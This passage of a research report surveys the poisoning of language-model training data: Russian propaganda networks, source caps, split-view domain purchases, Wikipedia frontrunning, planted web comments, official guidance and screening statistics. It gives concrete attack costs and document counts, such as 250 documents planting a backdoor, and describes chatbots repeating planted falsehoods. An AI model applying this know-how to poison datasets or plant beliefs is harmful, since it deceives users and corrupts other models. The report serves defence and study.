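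Even a network this well known is hard to list. NewsGuard counted 150 sites, while the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a figure of about 182 domains. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains and found nearly two million matching documents from 2024. His list probably includes unrelated outlets. The matches begin in 2013, ten years before the network's English and German sites started publishing, and two-thirds are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established news outlets with "Pravda" ("truth") in their names. He classed only 2.68% of the texts as hardcore propaganda. A developer who put all 306 domains under one cap might therefore throw out a good deal of honest journalism.

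DFRLab checked only the network's main English-language site, which had 37 pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later count is about 160 times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments, though the network appears to be trying to manipulate beliefs rather than plant a backdoor.

People disagree about whether any of this changes what chatbots tell their users. A chatbot can pick up a claim in training or find it by searching the web while writing an answer. Blocking a domain stops the second route at once but has no effect on text the model has already learned from.

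NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, according to The Decoder. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited one came from narrow questions, either NewsGuard's own or ones written to match stories that only Pravda sites carried. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly where there is a "data void", a subject that reputable sources barely cover. They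 also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The two results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that both fit the idea that propaganda does best on obscure subjects. The percentages depend mostly on which questions the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate of what an ordinary user sees. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, tried to estimate this in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* and came up with at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers a month in the European Union. But that figure depends on a series of assumptions, such as that Ukraine's popularity in Google searches indicates how often people ask chatbots about it.

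None of these audits isolates the effect of training. Alyukov and colleagues allowed the chatbots to search the web but did not require it, so a chatbot that cites a Pravda page most likely found it by searching.

DFRLab tested what was in one model's training data by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without web access, the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model's data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its material, so DFRLab could not test those pages. The model did reproduce the RT article almost word for word. It failed with material from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of that operation's sites. DFRLab concludes that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily reach a model. Developers do filter the crawl, but a model can also learn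 from a text without being able to reproduce it. The test shows that some state propaganda gets into training data, but not that the Pravda network has changed any model's beliefs.

TildeOpen's developers removed the network anyway, along with other domains under EU sanctions. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains, so a blocklist like this needs constant updating. The material also spreads through sites that no one would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda domains in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

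A smaller network shows how one source posing as several can mislead a model. The British think tank Demos studied three sites run by one Russian organisation under EU and US sanctions. The sites pose as a human rights group, a news service and a Western foreign policy magazine. When asked about a false story from the organisation, ChatGPT replied that many sources had confirmed it, and named the organisation as one of them. Five chatbots endorsed the organisation's fabrications in nearly 17% of about 3,000 answers, according to Glavcom's *Чат-боти почали поширювати російські фейки про Зеленського*, a Ukrainian report on the study.

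### What a cap buys

A source cap limits how much of the corpus one source may supply. Capping the largest sources reduces concentration quickly. The earlier corpus with 501 sources, for example, might hold a million documents, half of them from the large source. To bring that source down to 10% of the finished corpus, the developer would keep 55,556 of its 500,000 documents. Keeping 100,000, or 10% of the original million, would leave it with 17%, because the corpus shrinks too. The 10% cap raises the effective number of sources from 4 to 86 but removes 44% of the data.

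Limiting each source's share helps against a general loss of quality and against slanted text from a dominant source. A cap of ordinary size is useless against backdoors. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a cap of 0.1% still admits 100,000 documents from one source, 400 times the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments.

| Cap in a corpus of 100 million documents | Most documents from one source | Fewest sources that can fill the corpus | Sources an attacker needs to place 250 documents |
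|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.00025% | 250 | 400,000 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 0.00001% | 10 | 10,000,000 | 25 |

To hold every source to 250 documents, the developer needs a cap of 0.00025% and at least 400,000 independent sources. Keeping each source below 250 takes slightly more sources, and an attacker would still need only two of them. Tighter caps raise the number of sources an attacker must control, but 25 web domains are cheap. The cap becomes a real obstacle only if the developer can tell that the 25 domains have the same operator. For example, the 190 sites of the Pravda network could supply 47,500 documents under a limit of 250 per domain, but only 250 if the limit applied per operator.

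A cap against backdoors is also better set as a fixed number of documents than as a percentage, because the number an attacker needs stays about the same as the corpus grows. In Olmo 3's mix of 3.87 billion documents, a cap of 0.00025% would admit up to 9,675 documents from each source. Capping each source at 250 documents would require about 15.5 million independent sources to fill the same mix. Percentage caps are suitable for harms that depend on a source's share of the data.

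For planted beliefs, the share that matters is probably a source's share of the text on the subject. The 40,000 Pravda pages amount to about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, far below any likely cap, but a few of them may be the only text about a biological laboratory in Armenia. In the earlier printer example, an attacker added 500 pages favouring HP to 1,000 balanced ones. If the whole corpus held a million pages, a general cap of 0.1% would let all 500 through. A limit of ten printer comparisons per owner would leave the attacker with ten. Then 510 of the 1,010 pages, or 50.5%, would favour HP, as long as the balanced pages came from at least a hundred owners. To set such limits, the developer would have to sort documents by subject and choose which subjects to protect, which isn't practical for every minor product.

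Caps on domains don't stop someone who posts on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment planted on a random page from Common Crawl has a 0.13% chance of ending up in training data, after accounting for pages that don't accept comments. Getting 250 comments into the data would therefore take attempts on about 190,000 pages. These pages could belong to almost as many domains, so no domain would need to contribute more than a poisoned document or two, far below its cap. The source here is the commenter, and the crawl contains no reliable record of who that is. A developer can still treat comments as a separate class of text and either remove them or limit their total share.

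### What developers publish about their sources

Open corpora have become somewhat less dependent on the web. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a mix of about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web data, so its effective number of data types is at most 1.1. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from a pool of about nine trillion tokens, roughly 90% of it web pages, and cut the web's share to 76.1%. Their mix has 83% as many tokens from academic PDFs as the pool, but only 55% as many from web text. These weights apply to types of data, so they do not limit any one website's share.

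Ettinger and colleagues also save small, valuable sources for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run, because such sources would make little difference among trillions of tokens. A source can therefore be a tiny share of the whole corpus but a large share of one stage, so shares and caps need to be calculated separately for each stage.

Most commercial developers publish much less, but the EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. Providers that crawl the web themselves must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies may instead list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Providers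 must also name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate synthetic data.

These rules serve copyright holders and others with legal claims, but they are of limited use for judging concentration. Snapshots of Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so a provider that uses them has to name the dataset but not the domains in it. A website with 250 poisoned documents could easily fall among the 90% of domains that nobody has to list. The list gives domains but not their owners. The template does not ask for the proportions of the mix, and providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle of which covers one billion to ten trillion tokens. Readers therefore cannot calculate an effective number of sources from these disclosures.

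The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the notice, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Few providers had complied before enforcement began. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document that Microsoft did not label as one. The best summary came from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, for its Apertus models. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

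## Checking data as it is collected

A provenance record describes a source as it was when someone looked at it. Months may pass before a model trains on the data, and in that time a website can change hands or a vandal's edit can stay on a page for an hour. A developer with a trusted earlier copy can detect such changes reliably. Most of the web has no trusted copy, so the developer can only look for suspicious changes and estimate how much planted text gets through.

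### Lists of addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who trains on one has to download the pictures. Maintainers publish lists instead of images because of copyright, privacy and storage. The five billion pictures listed in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes. The list stays the same after publication, but whoever controls an address can change the picture it returns.

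Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this weakness split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user get different content from the same address. An attacker doesn't need to break in, because anyone can buy a domain name after its owner lets the registration lapse. The researchers estimated that, at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year, which is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images per target made the model mislabel the chosen picture in 60% of cases.

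Older lists are more exposed. Lapsed domains had hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, but only 0.71% of those in LAION-400M, from 2021. Even a new list can be exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought lapsed domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloads these lists by buying six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and answering every request with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier poisoning by searching two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one such domain in CC3M, a list of 3.3 million images, and its new owner was a domain trader showing advertisements. They found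 none in LAION-400M.

### What a hash proves

The defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one byte of a file changes. The maintainer computes a hash for each picture when compiling the list and publishes it next to the picture's address. The user's software hashes each file it downloads and discards any file whose hash differs from the published one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, the standard type, so a match shows that the user has the same file the maintainer had.

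A matching hash does not show that the file was sound to begin with. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, points out that a hash cannot reveal changes made before publication. The hash must also cover the right data. One release of LAION-5B included hashes of the image addresses and captions, which would still match if the image itself had changed. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of faces, both included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could verify them.

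The main drawback is false alarms. A website that compresses its pictures again or uploads sharper versions changes every hash without changing what the pictures show. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of CC3M and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, although the search for changed owners suggests that hardly any of them were attacks.

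Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would save most of those files. The COYO-700M dataset includes these hashes. However, an attacker can craft a harmful picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so these hashes protect against accidents more than against attacks.

Ownership records could help sort the alarms. Using exact hashes, Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M for domains where both the pictures and the owner had changed. They found just two more, both harmless cases of a lapsed registration. They only examined domains with more than ten images, and they were looking for past attacks, not testing a defence. Still, a reviewer can check three domains by hand, but not 1.8 million pictures. The method would miss an intruder who changes a site's files while its owner stays the same.

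After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But users have to turn on the check, and LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too, because many people would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. By the time the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024, three newer datasets had come out without hashes.

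Hashes also require users to trust the maintainer, who could replace a file and its hash together or give different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every address and hash, like the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates. Users could then check that they had all received the same list.

### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the copying software reached it, even if a moderator removes the text from the site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for deliberately timing an edit so that it is copied before a moderator removes it.

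Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could have timed edits to appear in the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other languages they checked, 22 were more exposed than English, with the worst at 25.3%. They based these estimates on public edit histories and made no edits themselves. They expect that limits on editing and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these percentages. Those limits would hardly matter for a backdoor that needs only 250 articles, a tiny fraction of English Wikipedia.

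Under both proposed remedies, a bad edit must survive longer to enter a snapshot. One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. Moderators of English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have only about a 10% chance (2.5 / 24) of being live when the software copied its article.

The other remedy is to copy everything, wait, apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, and then publish the snapshot. In the edit histories, moderators had undone 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so a one-day wait would leave 10% of them in the snapshot. Corrections from untrusted accounts should not be applied, since an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

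These percentages are probably too favourable, because they cover only edits that someone eventually undid. They leave out edits that nobody noticed, which a one-day waiting period would not catch. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies are weaker for articles with little activity, for languages with few moderators, and for subtle changes that look right to a human reader.

Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, still describes the snapshots as happening at known times, though it relies on the same research. A developer can also get some of the benefit without Wikipedia's help by comparing two snapshots. If a passage first appears in one and is missing from the next, a moderator quite likely removed it.

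### Comparing successive crawls

Common Crawl has no reviewed originals whose hashes could be used to check later copies, and no moderators who could remove malicious content if collection were delayed. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating the page as riskier if new user comments have appeared since the earlier copy, but they did not test this.

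Flagging every change would produce far too many false alarms. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M's pictures at release in November 2021 with what the same addresses returned the following April, 175 million of about 408 million had changed noticeably. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. Text pages may change even more often, and they note that there is no realistic limit on how much a legitimate page can change between visits. Checking only new comments is more practical, but it misses a planted comment that was already there when the crawler first visited the page.

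Carlini and colleagues also mention consensus, which the NSA's guidance recommends for crawled data. A developer might, for example, trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This rule is weak because one operator can run many sites. The Pravda network's operator ran well over a hundred. The developer would have to count operators instead of sites, and operators are hard to identify. The rule also discards anything that only one honest site has published, which may be the only rebuttal to a false claim on an obscure subject.

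### Measuring how much planted text gets through

Graf and colleagues took a different approach with HALFLIFE, a method for estimating the chance that text added to a random web page ends up in a finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page can carry the text) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(filters keep the page)

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the step before. To estimate these probabilities for comments, the researchers took pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and replaced the real comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3, the pool behind Olmo 3. Applied to a million crawled pages, their percentages leave the following numbers.

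| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%. Filtering accounts for most of this reduction, but it was not designed to catch planted comments and scores whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not survive significantly more often, possibly because a short comment barely affects the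 score of a long page.

They compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Someone who commented on every page that allows it could therefore affect more of the training data than someone who controlled all of Wikipedia. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards. Because filtering shrinks the total, the surviving comment pages would make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus, so in this respect the comparison understates how much of the data a commenter could affect.

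The estimate probably overstates the chance of inclusion in one respect, because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If an attacker could post only on those pages, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 comments into the data would take attempts on more than 800,000 pages instead of 190,000. This would hinder a person typing comments by hand much more than one using a program.

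HALFLIFE can also show that a way of inserting text into training data doesn't work. Outsiders can put text on other people's websites by buying advertisements, so Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Almost 93% were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. They found no text advertisements. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but in separate frames that text extraction does not read. The little text outside those frames was stray code or links that Google had generated. Developers can therefore worry less about automated advertising than about comments. The study excluded sponsored articles because the site's owner approves them.

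Rewriting pages with a language model after filtering removes most backdoor triggers, although it keeps about two-thirds of planted claims, as described earlier. In a test on 300 documents, the trigger survived in only 6.7%. At that rate, an attacker who needed 250 intact documents after rewriting would have to get about 3,700 through the earlier steps. The triggers in this test were meaningless strings, which a rewriting model tends to remove. An ordinary phrase or file path might survive more often.

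All the HALFLIFE figures come from simulation. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming anyone, so they could not measure how often real sites block automated posting. They used Common Crawl as a stand-in for the private crawlers of large AI companies, which may collect and filter pages differently. They also tested only one filtering pipeline. Its English-language filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, and a developer building a multilingual model would not use it in that form. The 0.13% figure is best read as an estimate for Dolma 3, and other developers would need to run the method on their own software.

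### Handling comments separately

Extraction software usually merges an article and the comments below it into one block of text, so later filters cannot distinguish the article from the comments. Graf and colleagues propose that the software detect comments and either remove them or filter them separately. As a rough estimate from their formula, removing nine out of ten comments would reduce the share surviving extraction from 71.9% to about 7%. The chance of inclusion would fall tenfold, to 0.013%, and an attacker would need about 1.9 million pages to place 250 comments. Removing comments would also discard useful discussion, such as corrections that readers post under a faulty recipe.

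They also propose provenance-aware filtering, which would flag pages with open comment forms or give them less weight in training. This doesn't require judging the text itself. By their figures, pages that accept comments without an account make up about 0.8% of the crawl (23% of 3.4%), so dropping all of them would remove little data overall, though it could remove a much larger share in particular areas, such as personal blogs.

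Website operators could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and removing repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, is used on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could close many comment forms at once. But a model developer has no control over these measures, and Graf and colleagues did not test any of them.

### Official guidance

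The *AI Data Security* guidance of May 2025 turns much of this research into instructions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write it. Under the guidance, those who compile datasets should publish hashes, periodically download the content at their listed addresses again, and remove or review anything that has changed. Users should check the hashes and discard any data that doesn't match. Those who publish snapshots should randomise the order or hold the text for review before release.

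The guidance goes further than the research does on what happens after collection. It says organisations should keep a signed record of every change to the data, which can be added to but not silently altered. They should also verify the database's signature before each training run, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. This protects against an employee or intruder who tampers with stored data, which a hash check at download cannot do. The guidance also tells buyers to consider asking suppliers for a formal certificate that their data contains no known compromised material, though its reliability depends on the supplier's own checks.

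One recommendation in the guidance is to add clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published later that year show that this advice is unsafe for backdoors.

The guidance mainly addresses organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors, government departments and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it. Companies that train large language models can hardly follow that advice. The NSA and its partners concede that they cannot yet prescribe precise filtering methods for these companies.

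In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published newer guidance on the whole AI supply chain, including data, models, software and hardware. Agencies from seven more countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, back the March 2026 revision, which is summarised in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The revision supplements the 2025 document and refers readers to it for data security.

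The main addition on data is quarantine. An organisation should put outside data on an isolated system, scan it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. This gives the organisation a fixed copy to examine, so the data cannot change between examination and training. The version that NCSC-NZ published says joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it cites no case and does not explain how a scan should recognise a poisoned document.

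## Reviewing the dataset for injected content

A periodic review starts with a list of things to look for, because neither a person nor a scanning program can recognise a poisoned document without some idea of what one looks like. Reviewers then read a sample of the corpus, search all of it for particular strings, and run automatic screens. People examine the flagged documents, decide what to remove, and record what they found. They repeat the review when a new source comes in or a filter changes, since either can admit documents that nobody has checked.

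### Choosing what to look for

Different kinds of poison leave different signs in the data. In the experiments described earlier, the backdoor that produced gibberish came from documents containing gibberish. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests usually comes from examples of compliance, which stand out in a fine-tuning set full of refusals. A planted belief may appear as the same claim on many seemingly unconnected sites. The review can also cover subjects that someone has a motive to distort, such as an election or a rival's product.

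A precise description of the attack greatly helps a reviewer find injected content. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) mixed 1,035 examples that carried a hidden code with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice questions and had GPT-5 review them. The instructions explained the attack and included the codebook, which real reviewers seldom have, and GPT-5 removed every coded example and kept every ordinary one.

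### What a random sample can find

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The chance that a random sample of *n* documents includes at least one of them is

chance = 1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^*n*

For a 95% chance of including at least one bad document, the sample size *n* has to be about 1.2 million. A sample of 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires a sample large enough to contain three bad documents on average. With 250 bad documents in the pool, the sample must cover 3/250, or 1.2%, of it.

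A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the corpus is clean. If reviewers read 10,000 documents and find no poison, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents in the corpus are poisoned. This corpus could still contain about 30,000 poisoned documents, 120 times as many as the backdoor needed.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise poison whenever they see it. If they miss half, the sample has to double. A single poisoned page can look much like the ordinary junk on the web, and reviewers may suspect an attack only after seeing several similar ones. For a 95% chance of including at least three of the 250 poisoned documents, the sample needs about 2.5 million documents.

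Dividing the corpus by source improves the odds only when reviewers spend more effort on the sources most likely to be bad, such as new ones and ones that have grown unusually fast. If reviewers treat all sources equally, and one of 10,000 sources with 10,000 documents each holds all the poison, they have to read about 120 documents from every source, which again comes to 1.2 million.

| Pool sampled, if it holds all 250 poisoned documents | Documents in the pool | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
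|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 100,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Sources added since the last review | 1,000,000 | 12,000 |
| One fast-growing source | 100,000 | 1,200 |

The reviewers may pick the wrong pool. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the poison is in the new sources. Reading 12,000 documents from those sources would have about a 48% chance of turning up at least one poisoned document, compared with 3% for the same number drawn from the whole corpus. Even if the chance that the poison is there were only 5%, reading the new sources would still be slightly more likely to find a poisoned document. It still makes sense to keep part of the sample for old sources, because an attacker can buy an established website.

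Provenance records make it easy to measure how fast each source is growing. For example, the Pravda network's main English-language site grew about a thousandfold in Common Crawl within a year, which would have put it near the top of any list of fast-growing sources. This method doesn't detect comments scattered across other people's websites, because no single site grows noticeably.

### Searching the whole corpus

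An exact search covers every document, so it finds rare strings that a sample could miss. Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take too long, so search tools build an index first. Infini-gram, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other.

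To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, works out which half contains the phrase, and repeats the check on that half. For a corpus of five trillion tokens, it takes just over 40 steps to find the first occurrence in the list and about the same number to find the last. The positions of these two entries give the number of occurrences. A reviewer who learns of a suspicious phrase can therefore find out almost at once whether it appears in the corpus and how often.

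What's In My Big Data, a set of tools from 2023, also counts features of a whole corpus, including its most common phrases, web domains and duplicates. By its count, about half the documents in RedPajama, a large open corpus, were duplicates. Counts can reveal strings that nobody thought to search for. If a string appears 250 times in this month's data and never in last year's, a reviewer can check where it came from. Most of these strings will be harmless, such as the name of a new product.

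Like the deduplication methods described earlier, exact search misses paraphrases and translations.

### Automatic screening

Near-duplicate detection finds some copies that exact search misses. To catch looser paraphrases, a developer can compute an embedding for each document, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group documents with similar embeddings. A tight cluster of pages from unrelated sites may have a single author, but such clusters are also common because many sites cover the same events, such as football matches.

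**Perplexity filters** flag text that a language model finds hard to predict. They work well on gibberish if they score short passages. Suppose ordinary text has an average prediction error of 2.5 per token (a perplexity of about 12) and gibberish has an error of 10. If a page of 10,000 tokens includes 100 tokens of gibberish, its average error is only 2.575 and its perplexity is about 13. A 200-token passage that includes all the gibberish would have a perplexity above 500 if scored separately. Fluent lies score like ordinary text in both cases, so the filters miss them. The filters can also wrongly flag tables and poetry.

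Quality filters are classifiers trained to distinguish good writing from bad. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a public filter on poisoned documents made of unrelated words and fragments, and it rated all of them as low quality. They did not report how many clean documents got the same rating, so it is unclear how much clean data the filter would also remove.

**Outlier detection** looks for documents that a neural network represents differently from the rest. Activation clustering, for example, divides the representations into groups and flags any unusually small group. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the documents furthest out along it. Both methods assume that poisoned documents are a minority and that their representations have something in common.

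Draganov and colleagues tested four outlier-detection methods on data meant to make a model favour one of four subjects, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The methods used representations from a separate text-embedding model. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the planted favourite in 30% to 82% of its answers, depending on the subject and the method. Removing a random tenth of the data instead gave a range of 36% to 78%. The test was difficult for these methods because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, which left no clean majority to compare against.

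**Language models as reviewers** can read for meaning, which the other screens can't do. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini in two ways. The basic version read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and removed examples that matched them. The fully informed version also had a description of the attack and its target. They compared the model reviewer with a word-frequency screen, which flags examples containing words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. The informed version of that screen used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference.

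| Dataset | Screen's knowledge | Word frequency: caught | Word frequency: false alarms | Language model: caught | Language model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | Basic | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |
| Backdoor with an obvious trigger word | Basic | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts about Hitler that give a model his persona | Informed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| "Israeli dishes", another set with indirect effects | Informed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
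| Hidden preference, four subjects | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | – | 0.1–1.2% | – |
| Hidden preference, four subjects | Informed | 4.3–5.4% | – | 1.4–5.8% | – |

Both screens caught every example of the obvious backdoor with no advance information about it. Some of the language model's false alarms on that dataset were also useful, because the flagged examples were misaligned even though they lacked the trigger. Neither screen caught more than 6% of the hidden-preference poison, and the basic language model flagged this poison less often than it flagged clean answers.

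The rates are low partly because the researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove every poisoned example in which it could detect a preference. A different reviewer might do better. But a determined attacker could filter the examples in the same way, so the low rates are a reason for caution about relying on any reviewer that an attacker can also run.

The basic version would also be much weaker on pretraining data, because it depends on there being at least one poisoned example among the 1,000 it processes first. If 250 documents in 100 million are poisoned, the chance of that is 0.25%.

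### Why most flagged documents are clean

Suppose a screen catches all 250 poisoned documents and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags one clean document in a thousand. Since the corpus has almost 100 million clean documents, the screen flags about 100,000 of them. People who check the flagged documents will find one bad document for every 400 clean ones. In general,

share of flagged documents that are poisoned = (250 × detection rate) / (250 × detection rate + 99,999,750 × false-alarm rate)

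The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.00025%, or one clean document in 400,000, for half the flagged documents to be poisoned. Draganov and colleagues measured far higher rates on clean answers. At 3.6%, a screen would flag 3.6 million clean documents, and at 7.8% it would flag 7.8 million. Those rates come from short answers to instructions, so they may differ for web pages.

False alarms matter less if the developer deletes everything that a screen flags. Losing 0.1% of a large corpus does little harm, but losing 7.8% is more serious, especially if the screen mostly flags a particular dialect or subject. A developer who deletes flagged data without reading it also won't learn that someone attacked the dataset, and the same source may supply more poisoned data later.

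A screen used this way doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, so a screen that removed 60% of 250 would leave too few for that attack. An attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents so that 250 would get through.

Grouping similar flagged documents before people review them saves a lot of reading. The screen in the example flags 100,250 documents, which can form at most 2,005 groups of 50 or more. If the poisoned documents share a trigger and end up in one of these groups, a reviewer who reads one document from each will find a poisoned one after reading at most 2,005 documents. An attacker can avoid this by varying the documents, though documents that plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger word must still repeat that word.

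### Human review and records

Human reviewers can also miss poisoned examples, some of which are designed to pass their inspection. Fendley and colleagues describe "clean label" attacks, in which every poisoned example has a label that a human judge would consider correct, so a reviewer who checks only whether the labels are correct will approve every poisoned example.

A developer can measure how much reviewers miss by adding known bad documents to their queue. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their detection rate is about 80%, and the sample of 1.2 million should grow to 1.5 million to compensate. This test only measures how well reviewers detect the kinds of injected content the developer thought to include.

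The record of a review should be detailed enough for someone to repeat it. It should list the sources and filter versions covered, the search terms, the sample size, the number of documents flagged and the reason for each removal. It should also give the number of documents from each source and on each sensitive subject, so that reviewers can notice if a subject with 5,000 documents in spring has only 3,000 in autumn. They can't find missing documents by reading the ones that remain. Fendley and colleagues point out that almost all research on poisoning deals with attacks that add or alter text rather than delete it.

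### The LAION-5B audit

A targeted review of LAION-5B, the list of more than five billion captioned images described earlier, found 3,226 entries suspected of pointing to child sexual abuse material. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies misuse of the internet, reported the finding in December 2023. The material had been collected by accident. Only about one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, so a random sample would have needed more than five million images for a 95% chance of including even one.

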